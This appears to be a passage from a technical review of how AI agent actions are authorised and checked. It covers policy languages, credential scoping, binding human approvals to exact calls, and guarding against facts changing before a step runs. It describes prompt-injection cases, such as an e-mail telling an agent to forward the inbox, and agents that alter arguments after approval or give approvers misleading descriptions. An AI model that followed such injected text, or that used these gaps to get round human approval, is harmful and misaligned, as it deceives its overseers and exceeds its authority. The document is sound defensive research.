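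Armesto and Kolb also define a version for cases where software can't establish the four conditions with certainty. It allows an action if the estimated probability that all four hold reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. This would suit a fare hold better than a production release. If a language model supplies the probability, the gate again depends on a model's judgement, and Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed.

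The categories overlap somewhat. The same-cabin rule appears in the semantic contract, where it defines an acceptable flight, and again in the institutional contract, where it limits what the agent may arrange alone. This overlap does little harm in a checklist. The paper reports no experiment on whether agents with four-part contracts make fewer unauthorised bookings, though it proposes benchmarks that could test this. Both authors are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two of the systems they use as illustrations.

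### Rules that developers write: AgentSpec

The most direct approach is for developers to write these contracts. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In its main example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. A rule triggers before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if he isn't, pauses the agent until the user confirms. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a fixed corrective action or have a language model re-examine the plan. For the release, a team could write a rule that triggers on publishing and stops the agent unless the test service has recorded a pass for that revision.

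An action that triggers no rule goes ahead, so developers have to foresee each kind of harm and write a rule for it.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of those programs. The paper claims a rate of over 90%, which seems to leave out two categories whose programs, on inspection, did not contain the fault in question. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The inspection also found 58 of the flagged programs harmless. In simulated household tasks, the rules reduced completion of hazardous instructions to zero in all ten categories, from as much as 79% for breaking and dropping things. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The rules also kept a self-driving system within traffic law in all eight scenarios.

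These results show that the language can express the necessary rules and that software can enforce them quickly, since evaluating a check took under three milliseconds. They are weaker evidence that developers would think of the right rules, because Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested.

They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. On cases that o1 had not seen, its rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For the household tasks, the reported recall was 70.96%, so roughly three in ten unsafe cases got through. Some generated rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files in its examples. Others were too broad. A rule against dangerous pouring, for example, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A related system, ShieldAgent, extracts its rules from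 an organisation's policy documents. Zhou and Zhang point out that enforcement of translated rules is only as good as the translation.

### Policies that need approval to widen: Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, reverse the default. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule also has a fallback: end the run, ask the user, or return a message so that the agent can try something else. The rule for the release might be

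allow publish when revision = "4be91c7" and target = "production".

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let Calls(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, then

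Calls(P′) ⊆ Calls(P),

and the new policy takes effect at once. If the solver finds such a call, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail. The e-mail contains a request for the agent to summarise the user's recent e-mails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes three more tools, and this expansion needs approval. When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model restricts Slack messages to that name. This change needs no approval because it only narrows the policy. One of the recent e-mails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction and proposes the tool that sends e-mail, the solver detects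 another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the material that agents read. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

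For these main results, the software approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% rate is therefore due to the policies the model wrote, not to the approval rule. Even a policy fixed at the start reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a tired employee would do. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests few interruptions, although this is a share of updates, not the number of questions per task.

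Progent guarantees only that an agent's calls stay within the permitted set. It does not protect against an attack that uses permitted calls, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid ones. Its rules test only a call's name and arguments. They have no fields for expiry, number of uses or evidence from a test service, so the publish contract would need other software for those.

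### Policies from trusted context: Conseca

Hidden instructions can also mislead a model that writes policies. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, address this by limiting what the model reads. Their system, Conseca, gives the model the user's request, the tools' documentation, and only the context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as folder names and colleagues' addresses. The model never sees the body of an e-mail. It writes a constraint for each tool with a reason that a person can read, and ordinary software enforces the constraints.

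Given a request to find unread work e-mails and answer the urgent ones, the model produced a policy that allowed Alice to send mail only from her own account, only to work addresses, and only if the subject contained "urgent". The policy forbade deletion altogether. The subject-line condition shows how a model can change the meaning of a request when turning it into a rule. The user cared whether the incoming message was urgent, but the rule checks the subject of the reply, which the agent writes itself.

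Tsai and Bagdasarian tried a prototype on 20 office and file-management tasks that they had constructed, and ran each five times:

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Denied inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, forbidding all changes | 0.0 of 20 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

The last column is based on a single planted e-mail that asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had asked it only to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent e-mails requested. The test is a good demonstration of the idea, but it is far too small to estimate how many attacks Conseca would stop.

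Restricting the policy writer to trusted context also limits what it can anticipate. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's e-mail, the policy writer can't read the e-mail and has to guess which actions to allow. Tsai and Bagdasarian consider both this and the model's imperfect understanding of what the user wants to be fundamental limits.

Later work has raised further objections to Conseca. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that an agent under an attacker's influence could predict the policy and reach a harmful goal through a series of harmless-looking steps. It adds that Conseca's security depends on assuming that the policy writer is safe. Shi and colleagues object that Conseca has no deterministic check on the policies its model generates. This matters less than it would for Progent, because Conseca sets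 its policy before the agent reads anything untrusted, but it still means that Conseca cannot catch a policy that was too broad from the start.

Revision 4be91c7 doesn't exist yet when the developer types "fix the bug and release it", so a policy that Conseca writes then can forbid publishing or allow it in general, but can't name the revision. Progent can add the publish tool after the tests, so the release manager would get the approval request once there is an exact revision to approve. AgentSpec's rule works for any revision because it looks up the test result when the agent tries to publish. A sensible arrangement would probably combine them, with standing rules from the developers, a narrow policy for the task, and a separate contract for the release.

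### From the approved policy to the credential

A correct contract can still fail to limit anything if its terms never reach the service that carries out the step. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one specific summary to one recipient, Alice. The policy records both restrictions correctly, but the system then issues the agent a credential (a digital token that the mail service accepts) whose only permission is "send mail". If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service confirms that the credential is genuine and delivers the message. Each component has followed its own rules, but the mail service had no record that only Alice was allowed to receive the summary.

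Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the terms of the policy, so that a particular network request becomes "send S to Bob". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows. The formula means that the policy must allow everything the implementation allows. In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains only "send S to Alice", but the credential also allows "send S to Bob". The condition therefore fails, even if the agent never writes to Bob.

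The condition doesn't require an implementation to allow every permitted message, so one that blocks some of them still satisfies it but does less useful work. The condition also doesn't check whether the policy matches the user's intent. If the user meant a different Alice, the implementation can satisfy the condition and still send the summary to the wrong person.

There are two ways to fix the mail example. The mail service can check the recipient and content itself, or a gate in front of it can check them and withhold the credential from the agent. The gate is usually easier with an existing service that supports only broad permissions, but it works only if the agent has no other way to reach the service.

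Software can check the condition automatically if the policy and the tool descriptions use a simple enough formal language, α never omits an effect, and the agent can't act outside the controls. The requirement on α is hard to meet because a tool's name and arguments often don't reveal what it does. For example, the publish contract forbids changes to the database, but a publish command may update the database as part of every release. If the release service has no record of this update, it will approve the command even though the command breaks the limit.

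Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts* to supply this information. An effect contract describes the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who may receive them, and what it may change elsewhere. If the description lists effects the tool can't produce, the gate will block legitimate work. If it omits an effect, the gate will miss unauthorised behaviour. The description also has to keep up with changes to the tool, because an update can make the tool start sending data to an outside company while its name and arguments stay the same. Program analysis, records of past runs and isolated trial runs can help find such effects, but if only the supplier can inspect a service's code, users will still have to take the description partly on trust.

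### What tokens can carry

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one application to act at another without giving it a password. An OAuth permission is often a broad label such as "send mail", so the restriction to Alice gets lost. With Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, a request can name one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard. The request for the release could list the operation, the revision and the target as separate fields. A companion standard, Token Exchange, lets the agent act for Emily under its own identity, so the application can distinguish the agent's call from hers. As Biometric Update notes, neither standard specifies what Emily may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it.

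When an agent passes part of its task to another agent, it should pass on only the authority that part requires. Tomašev and colleagues call this application of least privilege "privilege attenuation". It can limit operations as well as resources, for example to reading certain rows of a database. An attenuated token enforces these limits cryptographically. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that does this with Macaroons, tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. If the bug-fix agent asks a helper to watch the health checks, it could derive a token that permits only reading the status of production, and the helper could not remove that restriction to gain permission to publish.

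Attenuation keeps authority from growing as agents pass it on, but it doesn't ensure that the original authority was appropriate. CAPMAS chooses the initial permissions by matching their meaning to the task, and if those permissions are too broad, every token derived from them can be too broad as well. The service also has to interpret each restriction, and refuse the request if it can't, or an added line such as "only revision 4be91c7" will have no effect.

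The release service can't check every field of the publish contract from the token alone. A token can carry an expiry time and the words "one use", but it can't record whether somebody has already used a copy of it or show whether production is still running version 2.4.1. The release service has to look those facts up when the request arrives.

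## Making an approval cover exactly what is executed

A release manager can approve one revision of a program and end up with another in production if the release service checks only that an approval exists. *Binding* is the match between the effect that a person approved and the effect that the service executes. The approval therefore names the operation, the target and the other arguments, and includes a digest of any content too long to list, such as an attachment. A digest is a short string computed from the content, and changing a single character of the content changes the digest. When the agent's request arrives, the service recomputes the digest and compares every field with the approval.

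### The right change to the wrong ticket

Santos-Grueiro gives an example in which only the target is wrong. An approval lets an agent change the status of ticket 42 in a service that tracks problems, and the agent sends a request to change ticket 99. Suppose the new status is "closed" in both cases:

| Field | Approval | Request | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Set status | Set status | Yes |
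| Target | Ticket 42 | Ticket 99 | No |
| Digest of the content | Digest of "closed" | Digest of "closed" | Yes |

The approval is genuine and nobody has withdrawn it. Neither ticket has changed since the approval, so a check for outdated information passes. A service that checks only whether the agent has a live approval to close a ticket will close ticket 99. Comparing the approved ticket with the requested one is enough to prevent this.

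The service also has to execute the same request that it compared. One simple way to ensure this is to store the call that the person approved and run the stored copy. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a gateway that does so. If the agent sends its arguments again after the approval and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing. It computes the digest as

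h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)),

where Δ is a structured description of the effect, including the tool, the arguments, the targets, the user and the session. SHA-256 is a widely used function for computing digests. An effect Δ′ may run under an approval only if its digest equals the h in that approval.

Software can write the same request in several ways, so the JCS standard fixes one way of writing structured data. A payment that lists the amount before the payee means the same as one that lists the payee first, but the two texts have different digests. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a common form for agent actions, so that equivalent actions are written identically whichever framework they come from.

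A flaw in the common form can block good requests or admit bad ones. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes decimal numbers the way Python does, and Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a checker written in another language. That flaw only causes refusals. A form that ignored capitalisation would be more dangerous, because it would treat Report.txt and report.txt as the same file even though many servers store them as separate files.

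### Seventeen faults in released products

Mismatches between approval and effect have occurred in products that people use. Santos-Grueiro reviewed security advisories, which describe a fault and its fix, for OpenClaw and the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code. He set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each had to name a fixed version, an approval or standing permission, and a lasting effect outside what that permission covered. He excluded errors in parsing commands, forged approvals, approvals that the agent gave itself, and effects that ran with no approval at all. Seventeen advisories remained after he also left out four that people could reasonably read in more than one way.

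In twelve of them, nothing changed between the approval and the execution. The approval had never covered the effect:

| Mismatch | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The screen left something out | 2 | An installation dialog showed a command but hid its arguments |
| A different program or different arguments ran | 4 | A standing approval for one exact command also let the same program run with other arguments |
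| The command ran in the wrong surroundings | 4 | A person approved a run on one machine, and it took place on another |
| Another object passed for the approved one | 2 | A person approved a fixed revision of a plug-in, and the product used the latest revision of a branch with the same name |

In the other five, something changed after the approval. In three of them, somebody edited the command in a tool server's configuration, rewrote an approved script, or redirected a link that pointed to the approved folder. In the fourth, a change to the computer's search path made an approved command name refer to a different program. In the fifth, the operator tightened the policy while an approved action was waiting in a queue, and the action ran anyway.

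The two groups need different remedies. Checking the facts again just before execution can catch a rewritten script, but it does not help with the twelve, because a second check against the same incomplete approval gives the same result. The fixes for six of the twelve record more in the approval or show more on the screen. The fixes for the other six compare what is about to run with what the person approved. Vendors classified four of the five later changes as "time-of-check to time-of-use", the standard category for faults in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. They put none of the twelve in that category, so a developer who tests only for such changes could miss most of the faults in this review.

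Thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw, two concern Cursor and two concern Claude Code. These counts may reflect how closely people have examined each product as much as how well each one binds approvals to what it executes. Santos-Grueiro classified the failures himself. A language model independently classified twelve of the advisories and agreed with him on eleven, which is some reassurance but doesn't replace a second expert. The review shows that these faults occur in practice but doesn't estimate how often.

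### How frameworks match an answer to a call

When an agent framework pauses for approval, it holds one or more pending calls and waits for a person's answer. It then has to work out which call the answer belongs to. Santos-Grueiro documents several methods:

| Software | What connects the approval to the call |
|---|---|
| LangChain 1.4.4 | Position: the second answer applies to the second pending call |
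| OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 | One confirmation releases every pending action |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | The call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments |
| Claude Code | The documentation describes a new check of where a file path leads when the program opens the file |
| Codex | The documentation doesn't state what a one-time approval covers |

Matching answers to pending calls by position works only while the list of calls stays the same. If software removes the first call before the answers arrive, every later answer can shift to the wrong call. Giving each call an identifier solves this, but the arguments stored under the identifier can still change. Adding a fingerprint, a digest of the arguments, catches that change. Even when an answer matches its call exactly, the approval policy or the outside world may have changed, and neither LangChain nor OpenHands rechecks them when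 the tool runs.

Some products let the reviewer correct a call before accepting it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject a call. If the reviewer changes a payment from $500 to $50, the approval has to cover the $50 version and should no longer match the agent's original request.

Kodathala and colleagues tried to change calls after approval. They audited ten frameworks and toolkits, and in eight they could test whether the approved call was the one that ran. The OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval for running code and the Python toolkit for MCP ran what the person had approved. Google's ADK did not accept confirmations that didn't match the call, but anyone able to write to its stored sessions could change the arguments. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, another party or another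 piece of code could change what ran. An earlier paper had reported the problem in Agno versions up to 3.0.9, and the audit found it again in 3.1.3, the latest release tested.

The audit tested each framework's built-in approval feature. A careful team can add protection around that feature, for example by letting only a trusted service resume a paused run. But half of the frameworks tested did not guarantee that the approved call was the one that would run, which a developer who adds a pause to an agent may reasonably assume.

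### Showing the approver what will actually happen

Binding an approval to an action does little good if the person approving doesn't know what the action is. The MCP toolkit passed the binding test because the arguments stay on the server, where whoever answers the request can't reach them. In a separate test, Kodathala and colleagues had a server request approval for two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account. The user's side received byte-for-byte identical requests, because the toolkit forwards whatever message the server writes. Both payments went through after the user's side accepted. The MCP specification directs developers to another mode for sensitive requests, so the test shows the danger of using the ordinary form for payments.

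*Trusted rendering* solves this by having software outside the agent produce the approval screen from the bound effect. If the agent's description appears at all, it goes in a box marked as untrusted. In one of the study's examples, a user asks an agent to e-mail a report to their boss. The agent blind-copies an outsider and describes the e-mail accurately except for that copy. The researchers tested 15 language models as approvers. All 15 approved the e-mail when they saw the agent's description, and all refused when they saw a card that listed both recipients.

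Such a card takes some care to produce because the agent still chooses the values on it. The gateway in the study puts every recipient in the title, makes invisible characters visible, and marks long values it has shortened. It keeps argument names that come from the agent in their own section, so that an argument called "Verified" can't be mistaken for the gateway's own text. It also puts text in quotation marks to distinguish the word "true" from the setting true.

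The effect measured in people is smaller. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 80 unpaid volunteers to one of four approval screens and gave them six unsafe and six harmless requests. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact arguments approved 43.3%, and their median decision took 23.4 seconds instead of 16.3. Approval of harmless requests barely changed, at 91.7% and 90.0%. Each screen had only 20 people and the analysis was exploratory, so the size of the improvement is quite uncertain.

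Exact arguments probably helped so little because two thirds of the unsafe requests looked acceptable on their own. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine. A digest would ensure that the auditor received this exact file, but the reviewer couldn't tell from it what the file contains. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tested screens that show the user's original restriction and the file's history, and volunteers who saw them approved fewer unsafe requests.

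Terminal commands raise a similar difficulty, since a short command can start a long script. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that runs the command first, then gives the approver, a language model, the command and a report of its effects. If the approver allows it, the system keeps the resulting state. The approval matches what was executed unusually closely, because the command is not run again after approval, when its effects could differ. This method suits changes to files, which the system can discard, but not actions that it can't undo, such as sending an e-mail.

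### Testing an effect-bound gateway

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, Agent Step-Up (ASU), runs on a separate computer that the agent can't reach. When a call needs approval, ASU stores the call and shows a card on the user's phone. If the user agrees, the phone signs the digest with a passkey, a cryptographic key held on the device. ASU verifies the signature and runs the stored call once.

The October 2026 study compared ASU with weaker designs, such as a "yes" in the agent's chat, a one-time code, and a card that the agent writes. It ran 27,108 scripted trials in which the agent itself was the attacker. It also replayed 609 combinations of an ordinary task and a malicious instruction from AgentDojo. No people took part. Simple programs played the approver, each with a different weakness:

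| Attack | Simulated approver | Success against a weaker design | Success against ASU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the arguments, reuse the approval, extend it to a new recipient, or redirect a file link after approval | Sometimes overlooks a difference | 100% for each, when the approval isn't tied to the call | 0% for each |
| Describe a malicious call as the user's task | Compares everything on the screen with the task | 54%, when the agent writes the card | 3% |
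| Describe a malicious call as the user's task | Believes the agent's description whenever it appears | 54%, when the agent writes the card | 54% |

The first row follows almost directly from the design, and the researchers say they expected it. An approval that names one effect can't authorise another, however inattentive the approver is. The other rows depend on what the approver reads. For the approver that believes the agent, removing the agent's explanation from ASU's card cut the success rate from 54% to 5%. The 3% in the second row consists entirely of actions that the policy allowed without approval. It is a best case, because that approver never overlooks anything.

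ASU also lets a user tick "allow similar" to cover later calls. Under such a grant, the amount can vary up to a cap and free text can vary up to a certain length, but the recipient, account, file path and web address must stay the same. Without the option, an attacker could extend a permission to a new recipient 20% of the time when the approver sometimes overlooked differences. Offering it stopped that attack. But when the approver agreed without reading 30% of the time, offering the option raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless tick also approves later calls.

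The study tested every bound design on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, and each design completed all 97 without blocking a legitimate action. The designs needed an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four groups of tasks. This is good evidence that binding itself doesn't interfere with these tasks. It is weaker evidence of the burden on users, because the simulated approver was always available.

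The 15 language models are a more realistic test of automated approval. Across 23 attacks, they refused 30% of the time when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. They refused no harmless requests when they saw the description, but 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals cited placeholder text the researchers had put in the messages. Excluding those, the rate would have been about 2%.

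These percentages come from simulated approvers whose error rates the researchers chose, such as a 20% chance of missing a change in the name part of an e-mail address, so they aren't forecasts for human approvers. The researchers also built the gateway they tested, and each scripted attacker used only one technique. Their design uses a separate phone, but it made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own computer. However, no attack in the study took over that computer's display, which is when a separate phone should help most.

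### What a recent sign-in proves

Many companies already ask people to confirm their identity again before a sensitive action. The OAuth family has a standard for this, RFC 9470. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, give the example of a shop that wants a stronger or more recent sign-in for expensive purchases. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The application sends a request with its current access token.
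2. The shop's server refuses it and states what sign-in it requires, such as a particular method, or one within the last five seconds.
3. The application sends the user to the sign-in service, and the user authenticates.
4. The sign-in service issues a new token, which records when and how the user authenticated.
5. The application repeats its request with the new token, and the server checks those two facts.

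The token therefore shows that a particular person authenticated recently and by an acceptable method. Renewing it doesn't reset the recorded sign-in time, so an application can't make an old sign-in look new. But the example token in RFC 9470 describes the permitted action only as "purchase". It contains no item, price or delivery address, and the standard doesn't require any of them. An agent could show the user one order, obtain the token and then submit a different order.

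In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes a hypothetical case of this kind. An employee approves an order for machinery with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and the delivery address. The face scan is still valid evidence of who the employee is, but she never agreed to the new order. In the bug-fix example, a fresh sign-in at 14:00 would be equally good evidence of the release manager's identity whether the agent used revision 4be91c7, which the manager approved, or a07d2f3, which the manager never saw.

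A 2018 European regulation, which Kodathala and colleagues take as their model, requires that people making remote payments see the amount and the payee while authenticating. Changing either one invalidates the authentication code, so the approval doesn't carry over to a different amount or payee. The IETF draft specification *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a signed record that parties outside the organisation could use to verify a person's approval of one action.

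ASU uses an ordinary passkey sign-in for the same purpose. A passkey signs a challenge from the server, and ASU puts the digest of the effect into that challenge, so the signature connects the person to one exact call. However, the phone does not display the challenge it signs, so the user must still trust the approval page to show the matching card.

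## Checking that the facts still hold before a step runs

The contract for publishing revision 4be91c7 requires production to be running version 2.4.1. At 15:10 the release service checks this, finds 2.4.1 and starts to publish. If another team publishes version 2.5.0 between the check and the publication, the agent's release overwrites theirs, even though the approval was genuine, the call matched it exactly, and the check was correct when it ran.

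Version 2.4.1 is a *premise* of the approval, a fact the grant depends on. Other common premises are prices, account balances and passed tests. (Other sections cover withdrawn grants and changed instructions.) Software should recheck the premises when a step runs, but the protection this gives depends on where the check happens and what it compares.

### The gap between check and use

Programmers call this fault "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts as if it hadn't. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives a small example. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each try to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. For each request, the software does the following:

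1. Read how much the team has spent.
2. Check whether the transfer fits within the limit.
3. If it does, make the transfer.
4. Add the amount to the team's total.

If both requests reach step 1 before either finishes step 4, both read a total of 9. The software allows both transfers, and the team spends 11 credits. Peng and Wu call this *stale authorisation*.

Repeating the check just before step 3 shortens the gap, but another request can still change the data between the new check and the transfer. To close the gap, the check and the write have to be *atomic*, meaning that no other change to the same data can come between them.

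The gap between checking a fact and acting on it is much longer for agents than for ordinary programs because the model needs time to choose an action. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between a desktop agent's screenshot and its next click or keystroke. Over ten tasks with one model, the average was 6.5 seconds and the longest was 13.2 seconds. Human approval can extend the gap to days. Peng and Wu propose either reserving the credit while the person decides, so that no other agent can spend it, or checking the budget again after the decision. Reserving the credit keeps it available if the person approves, but ties up money that the person may decide not to spend.

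### TOCTOU-Bench and later measurements

Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) is the first study of this fault in language-model agents. They kept 66 of the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo that suited the problem, leaving out tasks with fewer than two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of the 66 were vulnerable, because an early call reads something that a later call depends on being unchanged. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book it.

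They tried three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the main model:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State integrity monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and software halts the agent before it completes such a pair | Detected 25% of vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference plans and 14% in the agent's own plans |
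| Tool fusing | Software runs a risky pair as one operation, so the model doesn't deliberate in between | The average gap in the Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only what the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about 8 tasks, or 12% of 66. The benchmark also counts plans that a change could disrupt, without making the change to see whether the agent does something wrong.

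Fusing had the largest effect because it removes the model's thinking time. But a fused tool that reads and then writes still has a gap of 0.07 seconds unless the underlying service makes the two operations atomic.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed web pages and five real websites, changing the pages after the agent looked but before it clicked. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600, but the price rises from $500 to $700 before the agent clicks. All ten agents failed. Three coped with buttons that moved, because they select a button by its identity on the page instead of its position on the screen.

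A warning in the prompt about changing pages made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then gave one of the agents software that watched the page and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed. The agent no longer failed in any of the 14 cases, each run ten times. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click, because browsers have no single operation that does both. The software can also stop the agent for harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers should let an agent submit an action with a precondition, and refuse the action if the precondition is false.

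Xu tried a similar check on desktop agents by comparing screenshots just before each click. It caught visible changes, but almost none that left the screen looking the same. A check therefore has to read the fact itself rather than infer it from a screenshot.

There is little early research on the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers in this category, TOCTOU-Bench and the browser study. Peng and Wu's paper followed in August, and two studies of which changes should stop an agent appeared in September.

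### Three guards

A system that blocks a step after every change will block many steps that are still safe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compare three guards that differ in which changes they react to:

- The *any-change guard* blocks the step if anything in the system has changed since the agent read its data.
- The *version guard* blocks it if the item that the agent read has a new version number.
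- The *condition guard* blocks it only if the safety condition for the step is now false.

In their example, an agent wants to promote a data snapshot, which means making a saved copy of a dataset the official one. The snapshot's record shows that it passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that policy allows the promotion. The record is at version 17, and the number goes up whenever somebody changes the record. The safety condition requires those three facts and intact data. One of three changes then happens before the promotion:

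| Change | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation, and its record moves to version 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit updates a counter in the record, which moves to version 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Monitoring software writes a note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe, so only the condition guard gets all three right.

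A database can apply the condition guard as a single instruction. In simplified form:

set promoted = true where id = this snapshot and validation = passed and promoted = false and policy = allowed and integrity = ok

The database tests the conditions and changes the record in one operation. If any condition is false, it changes nothing and returns a count of zero updated records, so the software around the agent can detect that the promotion didn't happen. For a version guard, the instruction tests "version = 17" instead.

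### Testing the guards on a database

Zheng and colleagues' test system, ShiftGuard, has sixteen operations from job scheduling, data pipelines, storage and access control. They include restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role. The researchers implemented all sixteen on the PostgreSQL database.

In the main test, a second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. This was just before the instruction if a guard checked and wrote in a single instruction, or between the check and the write if the two were separate. Each design went through 3,520 trials, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change. A script supplied the correct action each time, so the test measured the guards and not a model's judgement. A separate checker then examined what the database had stored.

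| Design | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

The first and last columns are shares of all 3,520 trials, and the middle one is a share of the 1,600 harmless changes. Safe completion also counts trials in which the other program had already produced the right result. The condition guard doesn't reach 100% because the action had become unsafe in many of the remaining trials, and blocking it was correct.

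The separate check did no better than no check because the test placed every change in the gap between the check and the write. In a second test, up to sixteen programs changed records at random times while agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds before acting. With sixteen programs, a 0.3-second pause and mostly harmful changes, writing without a check was unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. The separate check was never unsafe in more than 0.2% of attempts, because it came after the pause and left a gap of well under a millisecond. A last-moment check is therefore much better than none, but it's a poor choice for a production release or a payment, where an atomic check is possible and one mistake can be expensive.

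Locking the record scored highest because the other program had to wait for the agent to finish. The lock prevents a conflict during the write, but the harmful change may still arrive just afterwards. For example, a snapshot can fail validation just after the agent promotes it, and somebody then has to reverse the promotion.

Needless blocking gets worse as harmless changes become more common. In a test with the same sixteen programs and the same pause, where 70% of the changes were harmless, the condition guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the any-change guard 3.5%. Speed is a weak reason to prefer one guard over another. In the main test, the median time was 0.19 milliseconds for the condition guard and 0.10 for the version guard, both negligible next to the seconds a model takes to choose an action.

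Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so 45.5% is not an estimate of how often agents act on outdated facts. The comparison between guards is more informative because every guard faced the same changes.

### Who supplies the version number

A version guard compares the current version with the one the agent read. The runtime, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, can record the version number when it serves the read, or the model can include it in its request. Zheng and colleagues found that these two methods are not equivalent.

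In a replay of 3,456 proposals from three small open models, no unsafe writes got through when the runtime supplied the version, but 4.9% of decisions led to one when the model supplied it. For example, the model might read version 17 but write 18 in its request. If the snapshot then fails validation, the record moves to version 18, so the guard compares 18 with 18 and lets the promotion through.

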